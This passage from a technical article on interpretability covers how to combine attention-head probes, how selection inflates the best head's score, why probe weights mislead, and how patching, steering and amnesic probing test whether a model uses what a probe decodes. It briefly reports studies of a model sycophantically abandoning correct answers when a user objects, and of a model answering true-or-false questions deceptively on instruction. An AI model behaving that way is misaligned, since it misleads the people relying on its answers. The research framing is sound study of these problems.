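The sum of the heads' separate measurements is too high when redundancy exceeds synergy and too low when synergy exceeds redundancy. When the two are equal, they cancel and the sum is right by coincidence. Suppose the label consists of two yes-or-no answers. Both heads carry the first answer, and the second is the exclusive or of one bit from each head. Each head then carries 1 bit about the label and the two together carry 2, as if they were independent, although neither carries any information about the label that the other lacks.

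Some studies have measured redundancy and synergy between real heads, though not for information about a label. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) recorded the length of every head's output while models wrote 100-token answers. From these lengths, they estimated how much information pairs of heads carry over time, either separately or only when taken together. Interactions were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late layers. In Pythia 1B, this pattern emerged during training.

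We can't tell from the result which heads carry the same facts about an entity, because a vector's length leaves out its direction. The toy head from the beginning outputs (1, 0.4) for one person and (−1, 0.4) for another. Both outputs have the same length, so this method would treat them as identical even though a probe can separate them perfectly.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examined heads in the first layer of models including GPT-2 and BERT. Every group of three heads it tested was redundant, meaning that the three shared less information than their pairwise relations would suggest. This result also concerns how heads relate to each other, and heads can be closely related without carrying any information about occupation.

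### Six ways to combine heads

Let o_h be the output of head h, and let s_h = V_h o_h + b_h be the eight scores that its own linear probe gives to the occupations. W_h is the head's slice of the output projection. These are the usual ways to get one prediction for each person:

| Rule | Scores for a person | Data it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best head | s_h for the head with the highest accuracy | Training people to fit 1,024 probes, development people to choose one | Misses what other heads add, and favours a lucky head |
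| Mean of the top k | (1/k) Σ s_h over the k best heads | The same, with development people also used to choose k | The best heads may be near copies |
| Mean of all heads | (1/1,024) Σ s_h | Training people only | Uninformative heads drown the signal |
| Learned weights | Σ w_h s_h | Further people, on whom to fit the weights | The weights fit noise |
| One probe on concatenated heads | Σ U_h o_h + b | Many people or strong regularisation, for 1,048,584 adjustable numbers | The probe memorises the training people |
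| One probe on the sum | U Σ W_h o_h + b | Fewer people, for 32,776 adjustable numbers | Signals from different heads cancel |

All six rules are linear functions of the same head outputs, and the probe on concatenated heads can reproduce any of the other five. For example, setting U_h to V_h/1,024 for every head gives the mean of all heads. With unlimited data, this probe could therefore never do worse than the others. If it scores lower on test people than a simpler rule, the cause is the fitting, not a lack of information.

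Learned weights for combining the probes need to be fitted on people the probes were not trained on. A probe that has memorised its training labels scores very well on the people it was trained on, so weights fitted on those same people will favour the probes that overfit most.

Averaging the heads' scores is also different from averaging their accuracies. If ten heads are each 60% accurate, their average accuracy is 60%, but predictions made from their average score may be more accurate, because errors that the heads don't share partly cancel.

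The accuracy of the mean over all heads depends on how many heads are informative. Suppose there are two equally common classes and every head's score has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. In ten of the 1,024 heads, the average scores of the classes differ by 1, and in the rest they don't differ. If the heads' errors are independent, a single informative head classifies 69% of people correctly, the mean of the ten informative heads 94%, and the mean of all 1,024 heads only 56%. In practice the uninformative heads usually reduce accuracy less than this, because a well-regularised probe on an uninformative head gives nearly the same score to everyone and so adds little noise.

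### How the best of 1,024 heads scores by luck

Ranking heads by probe accuracy goes back to *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They used probes to choose a limited number of heads, then shifted those heads' outputs to make LLaMA models answer more truthfully. A slightly inflated probe score does little harm there, because the intervention itself shows whether the choice was good, but it matters much more when the score is the result.

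Suppose that none of the 1,024 heads carries anything about occupation. Each probe is then right for 12.5% of the 400 test people on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.125 × 0.875 / 400) = 0.0165

or 1.65 percentage points. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the best head should score about

12.5% + 3.25 × 1.65% = 17.9%

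That is 71 or 72 people instead of 50. The exact figure is slightly higher, because the number of correct answers can fall further above 50 than below it. If each head were tested at the usual 5% level, about 51 of the 1,024 would also pass by chance.

Real heads are not independent, which reduces the effect. If every pair of heads had accuracies with a correlation of 0.5, the expected best accuracy would fall to about 16.3%, and if all the heads made the same predictions, it would be 12.5%.

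Picking the best-scoring head also inflates accuracy estimates for informative heads. If 20 independent heads all had a true accuracy of 58%, the best of them would score nearly 63% on average. A researcher who reported that score would overstate the head's accuracy by almost 5 points, and might also conclude that it was more informative than the others.

The remedy is to rank the heads on the 400 development people and report the chosen head's accuracy on the 400 test people. The test people played no part in the choice, so an uninformative head will average 12.5% on them, however well it scored on the development people. The number of heads to combine should also be chosen using the development set.

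Shuffling the labels is little help in judging a probe's capacity on new people, but it can measure how high the best head would score by luck. The researcher shuffles the occupations, refits all 1,024 probes, records the best score, and repeats this many times. The resulting range of scores takes into account the real correlations between heads.

### HalluTracer: a plain average against learned weights

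*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, August 2026) compared several of these rules on head outputs. The labels concern truth rather than entities. On three of the four benchmarks, the model reads a statement and the probe predicts whether it is true. The paper tested six models, from Llama-2 7B to Qwen2.5 32B, which gives 18 combinations of model and data set.

Their method, which is also called HalluTracer, works like this:

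1. Take the output of every head at the last token of the prompt.
2. Draw three random samples from the training examples, with replacement, and fit a regularised linear probe to every head on each sample.
3. In each layer, keep the head whose probe has the highest ROC-AUC on the training data.
4. Average the chosen probes' scores over the three samples. This gives one score per layer.
5. Average the scores of all layers, with equal weights.

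The heads were ranked on training data, which favours probes that overfit. The reported results come from separate examples, so choosing heads this way didn't inflate the final scores.

The two alternatives used the same layer scores. One kept only the layer that best separated true from false statements in training. The other gave the layers learned weights. These are the averages over the 18 combinations, where the signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within each group:

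| Rule | Signal-to-noise ratio | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 1.90 | 87.5 |
| Learned weights | 2.17 | 89.6 |
| Plain mean of all layers | 2.11 | 89.7 |

The plain mean beat the best single layer in all 18 cases, by 0.55 to 5.15 points of ROC-AUC. The layer chosen as best also often changed with the training set. For Qwen2.5 7B on one data set, each of the five training sets led to a different layer.

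#### Why the learned weights gained so little

The learned weights came from Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method that maximises the signal-to-noise ratio. If d is the list of gaps between the two groups' average scores, one per layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores within the groups, the squared ratio for weights w is

J(w) = (wᵀd)² / (wᵀΣw)

and the best weights are w = Σ⁻¹d.

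A made-up example with two layers shows why equal weights can come close to this optimum. The gaps are 1.5 and 1.2, both scores have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Fisher's method then gives the layer with the larger gap twice the weight of the other.

| Rule | Signal-to-noise ratio | ROC-AUC if scores are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Better layer alone | 1.50 | 85.6 |
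| Equal weights | 1.56 | 86.5 |
| Weights of 2 to 1 | 1.59 | 86.9 |

Adding the other layer gains 0.9 points, and weighting the layers correctly gains only another 0.4.

In the real data, the plain mean kept at least 91.7% of the signal-to-noise ratio of the learned weights, and the two rules never differed by more than 0.72 points of ROC-AUC. Guo and colleagues analysed the possible gain with the Fisher ratio R, the best possible signal-to-noise ratio divided by that of the plain mean. They proved that

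R² = χ² + (1 − t)² / (1 − θ)

Here χ measures how well the differences between layers separate true from false statements, θ measures how strongly those differences vary with the mean, and t measures how much the separation they provide overlaps with the separation the mean provides.

On the training data, R was between 1.02 and 1.12. The differences between layers carried a signal, with χ between 0.56 and 1.09, but t was at least 87% of its maximum possible value, so the mean already contained most of that signal. If t had been zero and the other two quantities unchanged, R would have been between 1.33 and 4.93, and learned weights would have been well worth fitting.

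Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on the same training examples as the probes, which may have put the learned weights at a disadvantage. Weights fitted on additional examples might do somewhat better.

#### What happens with little data

Fisher's method has to estimate every entry of the covariance matrix, which is 528 numbers for 32 layers. To see how much data this takes, Guo and colleagues refitted only the weights, not the probes, on one sixteenth of the training examples. The learned weights then did worse than the plain mean in all 18 cases, by 0.2 to 9.2 points.

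Shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one, removed the loss. With shrinkage, the learned weights did slightly better than the plain mean in all 18 cases, by 0.01 to 0.58 points. These gains are a best case, because Guo and colleagues chose the strength of the shrinkage on the same examples they used for scoring.

Weighting individual heads is much harder than weighting layers. The invented model has 1,024 heads, so even with one score per head, the covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries to estimate from 3,200 training people. Learning the weights would require strong shrinkage or far fewer heads.

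#### Does it matter which head the researcher reads?

In three of the models, Guo and colleagues replaced the best head in every layer with a random one. After averaging over all layers, ROC-AUC fell by at most 0.7 points. Averaging the best five heads in each layer, instead of using only the best, changed ROC-AUC by at most 0.1 points. Using the worst head in every layer lowered it by 0.5 to 3.7 points compared with using the best.

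These heads were largely redundant. Within a layer, the predictions of different heads had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.75. The effective rank, which estimates how many independent sources would vary as much as the heads do, was between 3.5 and 5.7 for layers of 28 or 32 heads. Heads that predict the same label will be somewhat correlated even if their errors are completely independent. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.2, about what a single layer achieved on this data set, that correlation would be roughly 0.26. The measured correlations are far higher, so the heads must share many of their errors too.

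Reading the best head in each layer still missed some information. When Guo and colleagues used the whole residual stream instead, ROC-AUC rose by about 2 points in all five models they tested on one of the three data sets, and hardly changed on the other two.

They did not test labels about entities, so we don't know whether a plain average would work as well for occupations. It might not, because Chughtai and colleagues found that only some heads extract a person's attributes, while others respond mainly to the words of the question. A random head would then often carry little information about Edda Marlow, and including such heads in the average would dilute the signal.

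#### Averages of values that no probe has processed

HalluTracer averages the scores of probes that have already learned from labels which direction in each head points towards "false". Equal weights may work less well on raw measurements. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, predicted whether a model's answer was correct from how widely each head spreads its attention. For attention weights a_j, their measure is

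1 − Σ_j a_j²

which is 0 if a head attends to a single token and approaches 1 if it spreads its attention evenly over many. They compared a plain average over all heads with learned weights, fitted on up to 30,000 examples.

When the training and test questions came from the same data set, learned weights raised ROC-AUC by 0.141 over the plain average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the questions came from different data sets, the gain was 0.001. The weights apparently reflected which heads mattered for the training data set, and that pattern didn't hold for the others. Something similar could happen with entities if a researcher fitted weights on physicists and painters from one country and tested them on people from another.

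### Signals concentrated in a few heads

Other studies have found much larger differences between heads. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer. They trained a linear probe on each head of Gemma-3 4B and Llama-3.2 3B to distinguish cases where the model kept its answer from cases where it gave in. Probes on only a few heads reached high accuracy, and most of those heads were in the middle layers.

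Even when a map shows high probe accuracy for only a few heads, the rest of the model may still carry the information. In the same Gemma model, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLP outputs reached 97.3% at around layer 10. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, so the probes may be partly detecting wording, such as the apology that tends to come first in examples where the model gives in.

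The ranking also depends on the label. Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 best heads for sycophancy with the 32 best for the truthfulness labels of *Inference-Time Intervention*, and only about a third were on both lists. The best heads for occupation may not be the best for birthplace, so each attribute needs its own ranking.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) also found the useful signal concentrated in a few heads when they developed *ATTNPO*, a method for shortening a model's written reasoning. They tested how often each head attended more to a necessary step of the reasoning than to a superfluous one. The best head did so for 95% of pairs in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 96% in one with 7 billion, while most heads were no better than chance. Averaging a few of the best heads helped slightly, but adding more soon brought no further gain or made the result worse. This is the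 dilution that a plain average risks, although they measured attention weights, not head outputs.

The contrast with HalluTracer may come from the labels, but the two approaches also measure different things. Guo and colleagues compared random and best heads after averaging over the whole depth of the model, where good layers can make up for poor ones. They found that the ROC-AUC of individual heads on training data varied little within a layer. However, a probe with 128 inputs can beat chance on its training examples even when the head is uninformative, which makes heads look more alike than they are. Plotting held-out accuracy for every head would therefore help a researcher studying entities choose between using the best few heads and averaging them all.

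### Counting the heads behind a probe's decision

A probe that reads many heads at once gives another way to measure concentration. Popovič and Färber introduced HeadScore, which divides a probe's decision among the heads. Their probe classifies the relation between two entities and reads selected numbers x_m from the separate head contributions. If c is the relation it predicts, the score of head h is

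HeadScore_h = Σ_m (W_c,m − Σ_k π_k W_k,m) x_m

where m runs over the selected numbers from head h and k over all the other relations. The weights π_k come from a softmax over the probe's scores for these relations, so the closest competitors count most. A positive HeadScore means that the head pushed the probe towards its prediction, and a negative one that it pushed against it.

Popovič and Färber count the important heads by ranking all heads by the absolute value of their scores and taking the smallest number of top heads that make up at least 95% of the total. For example, if three heads had scores of 6, −3 and 1, the absolute values would add up to 10. The top two heads would account for 90%, so the count would be three. The probe was more precise for relations with fewer important heads.

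The count doesn't directly measure how many heads carry the relation. Two heads with scores of +100 and −100 cancel in the decision but dominate the ranking. A number that stays near 5 for every example can also contribute a lot to a HeadScore, although it hardly distinguishes the relations. The probe received only the numbers that Popovič and Färber selected, so a head with none of them scores zero whatever it carries. They state that HeadScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's internal computation.

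### Why a probe's weights describe the probe

A large weight on a head doesn't show that the head carries the label. Suppose head A outputs the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2, and head B outputs only that same noise:

A = label + noise
B = noise

A probe on A alone is right 69% of the time, and a probe on B alone 50%. A probe on both can compute A − B and is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the two heads look equally important, but B by itself contains no information about the label and helps only by canceling the noise in A. These results don't show that the model itself subtracts B from A.

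Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem before it became important for language models. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) warns that a model can give large weights to uninformative inputs and near-zero weights to informative ones. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that even in a linear model, the direction of the weights depends largely on what the model has to cancel out.

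An informative head can get a weight of zero if another head carries the same information. If two heads give identical measurements, weights of 1 and 0 produce the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. A penalty on squared weights is smaller for the even split, while a penalty on absolute values is the same for both.

#### Patterns instead of weights

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) distinguishes between a filter, the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern, the direction in which the vectors move when the concept changes. A linear probe's weights w are a filter. Multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives the pattern:

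a = Cov(x) w

In the noise example, A has a variance of 5, B has a variance of 4, and their covariance is 4. The pattern is therefore (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly assigns zero to head B.

A probe's weights and its pattern differ greatly in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared them for 150 linear probes on hidden states. The median cosine between weights and pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5 7B (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also changed more than the pattern with the choice of training questions. Patterns or differences between averages are therefore better than weights for showing which heads vary with occupation.

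#### Removing a head from the probe

One can also measure how much the probe's accuracy falls without a given head. *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers* (2026) trains a linear probe on a vector with one block per head, replaces one block with its average over the data, and calls the resulting drop in accuracy the head's causal importance.

However, the intervention changes only the probe's input, so the result still describes the probe. In the noise example, replacing head B with its average lowers accuracy from 100% to 69%, which makes B seem important. With two identical heads weighted 0.5 each, replacing either one leaves the sign of the probe's score unchanged. Accuracy doesn't fall, so both heads seem unimportant even though each carries the label perfectly.

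#### Adding heads one at a time

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues expected weights to be an unreliable guide to which parts of a vector matter, because they depend on correlations between inputs, on variance and on regularisation. They selected individual numbers by how well a probe predicted held-out labels from them. The same approach works for heads:

1. Choose the head whose probe has the lowest cross-entropy on the development people.
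2. Pair it with each remaining head in turn, fit a probe to both outputs, and keep the best pair.
3. Continue until another head no longer lowers the cross-entropy noticeably.
4. Score the final set once on the test people.

This procedure handles identical heads correctly, because adding a copy of a head already chosen does not lower the cross-entropy. The number of heads it selects is the number the probe needs, which can be smaller than the number that carry the information.

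Choosing ten heads this way requires fitting 10,195 probes. To avoid refitting, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues described each class by a normal distribution with its own averages and covariance matrix. After fitting this probe once, a researcher can get the probe for any subset of the inputs by deleting the entries for the other inputs. For grammatical properties, 35 of BERT's 768 numbers on average gave a reasonable share of the information, with diminishing returns from adding more. For all 1,024 heads, each class's covariance matrix would have 8.6 billion distinct entries, so the researcher would first have to consider fewer heads or compress each head's output.

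Their probe can also detect an exclusive or between two heads, which a linear probe can't. It can do so because the two heads' numbers vary together in one class and in opposite directions in the other. A search that adds one head at a time will probably still miss such a pair, since neither head improves the prediction without the other.

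## Checking whether the model uses what the probe reads

Searching over heads and combining them can raise a probe's score, but Barez and colleagues warn that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the model's internal vectors and see whether its output changes.

### Presence, use and expression

A high probe score supports only the first of these claims:

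| Claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Score a probe on new people, with controls and baselines | A probe on a head output predicts that Edda Marlow is a physicist |
| The model uses it | Change the information inside the model and compare the outputs | Removing it makes the model worse at naming her occupation |
| The answers show it | Ask the model | The model answers "physicist" |

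Whether the model uses a piece of information depends on the prompt. If the prompt asks where Marlow was born, removing her occupation from a subject head's output would probably not change the answer. The same information could be essential if the prompt asked what she did for a living. A model can also use information without showing it in its answers, for example when the information raises the right answer's score but not enough to make it the highest.

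### Patching, removal and steering

The toy head from the beginning outputs (1, 0.4) for a physicist, say, and (−1, 0.4) for a painter. Three common tests check whether the model uses this difference.

Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into another:

1. Run the model on the physicist's prompt and store the head output, (1, 0.4).
2. Run it on the painter's prompt, but replace the head output (−1, 0.4) with the stored one.
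3. Let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the output for the physicist's prompt.

Researchers often measure the last step with logits, the model's scores for words before the softmax. Suppose the logit of "physicist" minus that of "painter" is 4 on the physicist's prompt, −2 on the painter's, and 1 after patching. The patch recovered (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 50%, of the difference. Patching replaces the whole vector, so the effect may come from something other than the occupation.

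Removing a direction is more specific. For a direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

h′ = h − (h · w) w

With w = (1, 0), both people's outputs become (0, 0.4), so no probe on this head can distinguish them. The researcher then checks whether the model can still name their occupations.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction d:

h′ = h + α d

With d = (1, 0) and α = −2, the physicist's output becomes the painter's. If the answer changes too, the model responds to this direction. But a large α can produce vectors that never occur in normal use, and the model's response to them may not reflect how it usually works.

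Interventions sometimes fail. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steered a model's hidden states in the direction that most increased a probe's preference for a chosen answer. The steering failed a check the paper had set in advance, so the paper called the result uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. This caution is justified because the output can stay the same either when the model doesn't use the information or when the steering doesn't work.

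### KEEN after fine-tuning

Gottesman and Geva tested whether KEEN's predictions of a model's accuracy still hold after the model changes. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, without retraining the probe. For these entities, accuracy rose by 0.16 on average and the probe's score by 0.18. For 256 other entities, accuracy fell but the score hardly changed.

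To find out why, they took a model fine-tuned on one person's Wikipedia page and selected 85 other entities whose accuracy had fallen without a fall in the probe's score. Average accuracy for these entities had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24, while the score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. They then used patching to test whether the model still held the answers:

1. Ask the fine-tuned model a question about the entity.
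2. Store the hidden states at the name's tokens from one of layers 20 to 23.
3. Insert them at the same tokens in layer 30, the second-to-last layer, so that they skip the processing in between.
4. Let the model finish and check its answer.

Accuracy rose by 0.24 on average, almost to its original level. The patch changed only the vectors at the name, so the recovered information must have reached the final position through attention in the last layer or two. In a second version, Gottesman and Geva moved the hidden states of all tokens into layer 30 of the original model, and accuracy rose by 0.27. They conclude that the middle layers still encoded the facts and that the later layers of the fine-tuned model suppressed them.

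The patching results probably overstate how much the model retained. A question counted as correct if patching from any of the four layers gave the right answer, so the model had four attempts at each question. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one would succeed 67% of the time. The real attempts are surely correlated, which reduces the effect, but some results still look too good. For "A Whole New World", patching within the fine-tuned model raised accuracy from 0.20 to 0.80, twice the 0.40 measured before fine-tuning. Gottesman and Geva also selected the 85 entities because the probe's score and accuracy diverged on them, so these entities can't show how often that happens.

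The experiment shows that a probe can measure what a model's middle layers contain reasonably well but still predict the model's answers poorly. A score of 0.49 is about twice the fine-tuned model's accuracy, but it may be close to the share of questions for which the model still holds the facts. KEEN can't detect a change that affects only layers after the ones it reads. The recovered answers suggest that the score probably stayed the same because the model retained the knowledge, but the probe's reliance on stable properties such as fame may also have contributed.

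### A model that always answers "yes"

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, studied an extreme gap between the information in a model's vectors and its answers. They gave Qwen3-0.6B sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model always answered "yes", so it was right 50% of the time. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ROC-AUC of 0.964 when tested on arguments with logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

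The model's own scores also contained most of this information. Its answer depends on the margin

m = logit("yes") − logit("no")

and is "yes" whenever m is above zero. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ROC-AUC of 0.887, without any probe. But it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The model tended to give invalid conclusions lower margins, just never low enough for a "no". When Villuri and colleagues moved the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures, accuracy rose to 81%.

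The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 in this model and by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion parameters. A researcher who finds that a probe outperforms a model's answers should therefore also compare the probe with the model's output scores before describing the knowledge as hidden.

The probe could also have classified the conclusions without using the premises, since false conclusions may sound less plausible. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt and fitted a new probe to the resulting hidden states. This candidate-only control scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises, so a large part of the answer could be predicted from the conclusions alone. The control scored 0.933 on conclusions made invalid by negation, but only 0.592 on those made invalid by swapping roles, which leaves the words the same. The probe with premises scored 0.915 on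 the role swaps. The high overall score therefore reflects both checking the conclusions against the premises and judging their plausibility.

In another task, the model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves. The false positions were correct answers to other questions, and the candidate-only control scored 0.500. On short paths, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On longer paths, both were below 0.6, which suggests that the model had mostly failed to work out the position.

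For an entity probe, the equivalent control keeps the sentence but removes the name or replaces it with a random one. If the probe still predicts the original person's occupation, it must be getting the answer from the rest of the sentence.

Villuri and colleagues did not change the model's internal vectors. Their results show that information about validity reaches the output scores, but not that the model computes those scores from the direction the probe reads.

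### Directions for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues intervened on the model using directions they found with sparse autoencoders. At the last token of an entity's name, one direction was active almost only for known entities and another almost only for unknown ones. They then gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the model declined to answer some of them for lack of information. When they steered it with the unknown direction, it refused almost every question. Steering with the known direction slightly reduced refusals and, in one example, made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

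The steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream it was added to, so these results alone are weak evidence about the model's normal behaviour. Removal gives better evidence. Ferrando and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown direction:

W′ = W − W dᵀ d

The edited model refused far less often, which suggests that the original model uses this direction to decide when to refuse.

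The directions also affect how much later heads attend to the name. Some heads in layers 18 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B move attributes from the name to the final position, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown direction at the end of the name lowered this attention, even for known entities, while steering with the known direction raised it.

In the toy head, the start token and the name score 1.39 and 0, so the name gets 20% of the attention. Suppose steering lowers the name's score to −1.39 and leaves the value vectors unchanged. The name's share then falls to about 6%, and the head output changes from (1, 0.4) to about (0.29, 0.47). The first coordinate, which separates the physicist from the painter, shrinks by about 70%, even though the steering direction contains nothing about occupations. Familiarity can therefore affect how much of an attribute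 reaches an attention output.

Steering had a weaker effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the known-entity direction increased this tendency only slightly. Steering also affected refusals less in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

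### Which attention layers copy a name

He and colleagues combined patching with blocked attention to test which layers Qwen3-8B uses to copy a name from the prompt. To find out whether a window of layers is sufficient, they did the following:

1. Run the prompt with the name up to the start of the window, and store the hidden state at the name.
2. Insert it at the start of the window in a prompt that has another word in place of the name. Run the model to the end of the window, and store the hidden state at the final position.
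3. Insert that hidden state at the end of the window in a fresh run without the name, and let the model answer.

The other tokens can't attend to the name in any of these runs. If the model still produces the name, the final position must have read it inside the window.

To test whether a window is necessary, He and colleagues blocked attention to the name within it. They set the name's weight to zero after the softmax and left the other weights alone. Geva and colleagues blocked attention before the softmax, which gives the name's share to the other tokens. In the toy head, blocking the name before the softmax gives an output of (0, 0.5), and blocking it afterwards gives (0, 0.4). Blocking it afterwards avoids mistaking the effect of extra attention to other tokens for the effect of removing the name.

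Both tests pointed to the same two groups of layers in the second half of the model. The tests changed what the layers could read, so unlike a probe, they provide evidence that the model uses the information. The evidence for sufficiency is narrower because He and colleagues tested only single-token names and excluded prompts on which the model already failed when other tokens couldn't attend to the name.

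Those other tokens generally don't store the name, but they still affected the answers. When they couldn't attend to the name but the final position still could, nearly half of the answers were another form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompts, the model often gave a wrong name or none, and its late layers attended much less to the name. Restoring the final position's original attention to the name fixed almost all of these answers. The other tokens therefore help direct attention to the name, which an identity probe on their vectors could easily miss.

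### Features that matter to the probe but not the model

A probe and a model may rely on different features even when both respond to the same concept. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2 9B while the model followed instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responds to small changes in them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings.

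Removing features that ranked high both for the probe and for influence on the answer changed 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had selected the shared features for their influence on the answer. On statements they had not used for ranking, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Still, the results show that a feature's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its influence on the model.

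*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer separation between the features that affect a probe and those that affect the next token, using toxic text in Gemma-2 2B. Removing features that contributed only to a toxicity probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing features that contributed only to the next token changed that token every time but lowered the probe's score only to 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the next token in 25% of cases. The experiment measured effects on only one token, so the model may still use its recognition of toxic text later in an answer.

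### Removing everything a linear probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by trying to remove all information about it from BERT's vectors. They fitted a linear probe to the vectors, removed the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what was left, repeating this until a probe did no better than always choosing the most frequent label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

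BERT could see the words it had to predict and got 94% of them right before any removal. These are the results for its last layer, whose vectors have 768 numbers:

| Property | Probe accuracy (most frequent label) | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
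| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases well, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. The probe for named entities was only 7 points more accurate than always guessing the most frequent label, yet removing named-entity information lowered BERT's accuracy by 11 points. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in BERT's accuracy after removal.

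Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries only after the last layer in this experiment, so BERT may still use them in earlier layers. When they hid the words to be predicted and removed the boundaries from middle layers, accuracy fell somewhat. Later layers can also rebuild a removed property. After the researchers removed the 12-class part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so other traces remain.

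The large loss for syntactic relations is hard to interpret because the researchers removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When they gave BERT the correct relation labels back as extra inputs and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for syntactic relations and the two sets of parts of speech in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). With the original method, random removal did more damage than the real removal for two of these three properties. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all the others. For syntactic relations, removing 41 directions lowered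 a new probe's accuracy to 14%, close to the 11% from always guessing the most frequent label. BERT still got 79% of words right, compared with 94% after random removal. BERT therefore seems to use syntactic relations, but the loss is about 15 points instead of 87. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a label, led to similar conclusions.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

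Many studies remove only the single direction that a probe uses. Jiang argues that this can't show whether a model needs the information, because a new probe can often still find it. In Jiang's example, a vector contains the same yes-or-no label twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose the probe reads only the first number. Setting that number to zero gives (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the label perfectly from the second number. The model's output won't change if it gets the label only from the second number, and may collapse if it relies on the first, even though the label is still available. Neither result shows whether the model could work without the label.

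Jiang found both patterns in small models trained on symbolic tasks. In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe still scored 100%. On two other tasks, accuracy fell by at most 4.9%. One of these was parity, where the model decides whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A new probe on one parity model scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal.

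The conclusions changed when Jiang used the iterative method of Elazar and colleagues and measured the damage as

relative loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On parity and the other task, the loss was now 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 0.04 when the same number of random directions were removed. In two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on parity, the losses were 0.71 and 0.89, compared with less than 0.03 for random directions. The models therefore relied heavily on the information, even though removing one direction had caused only small losses.

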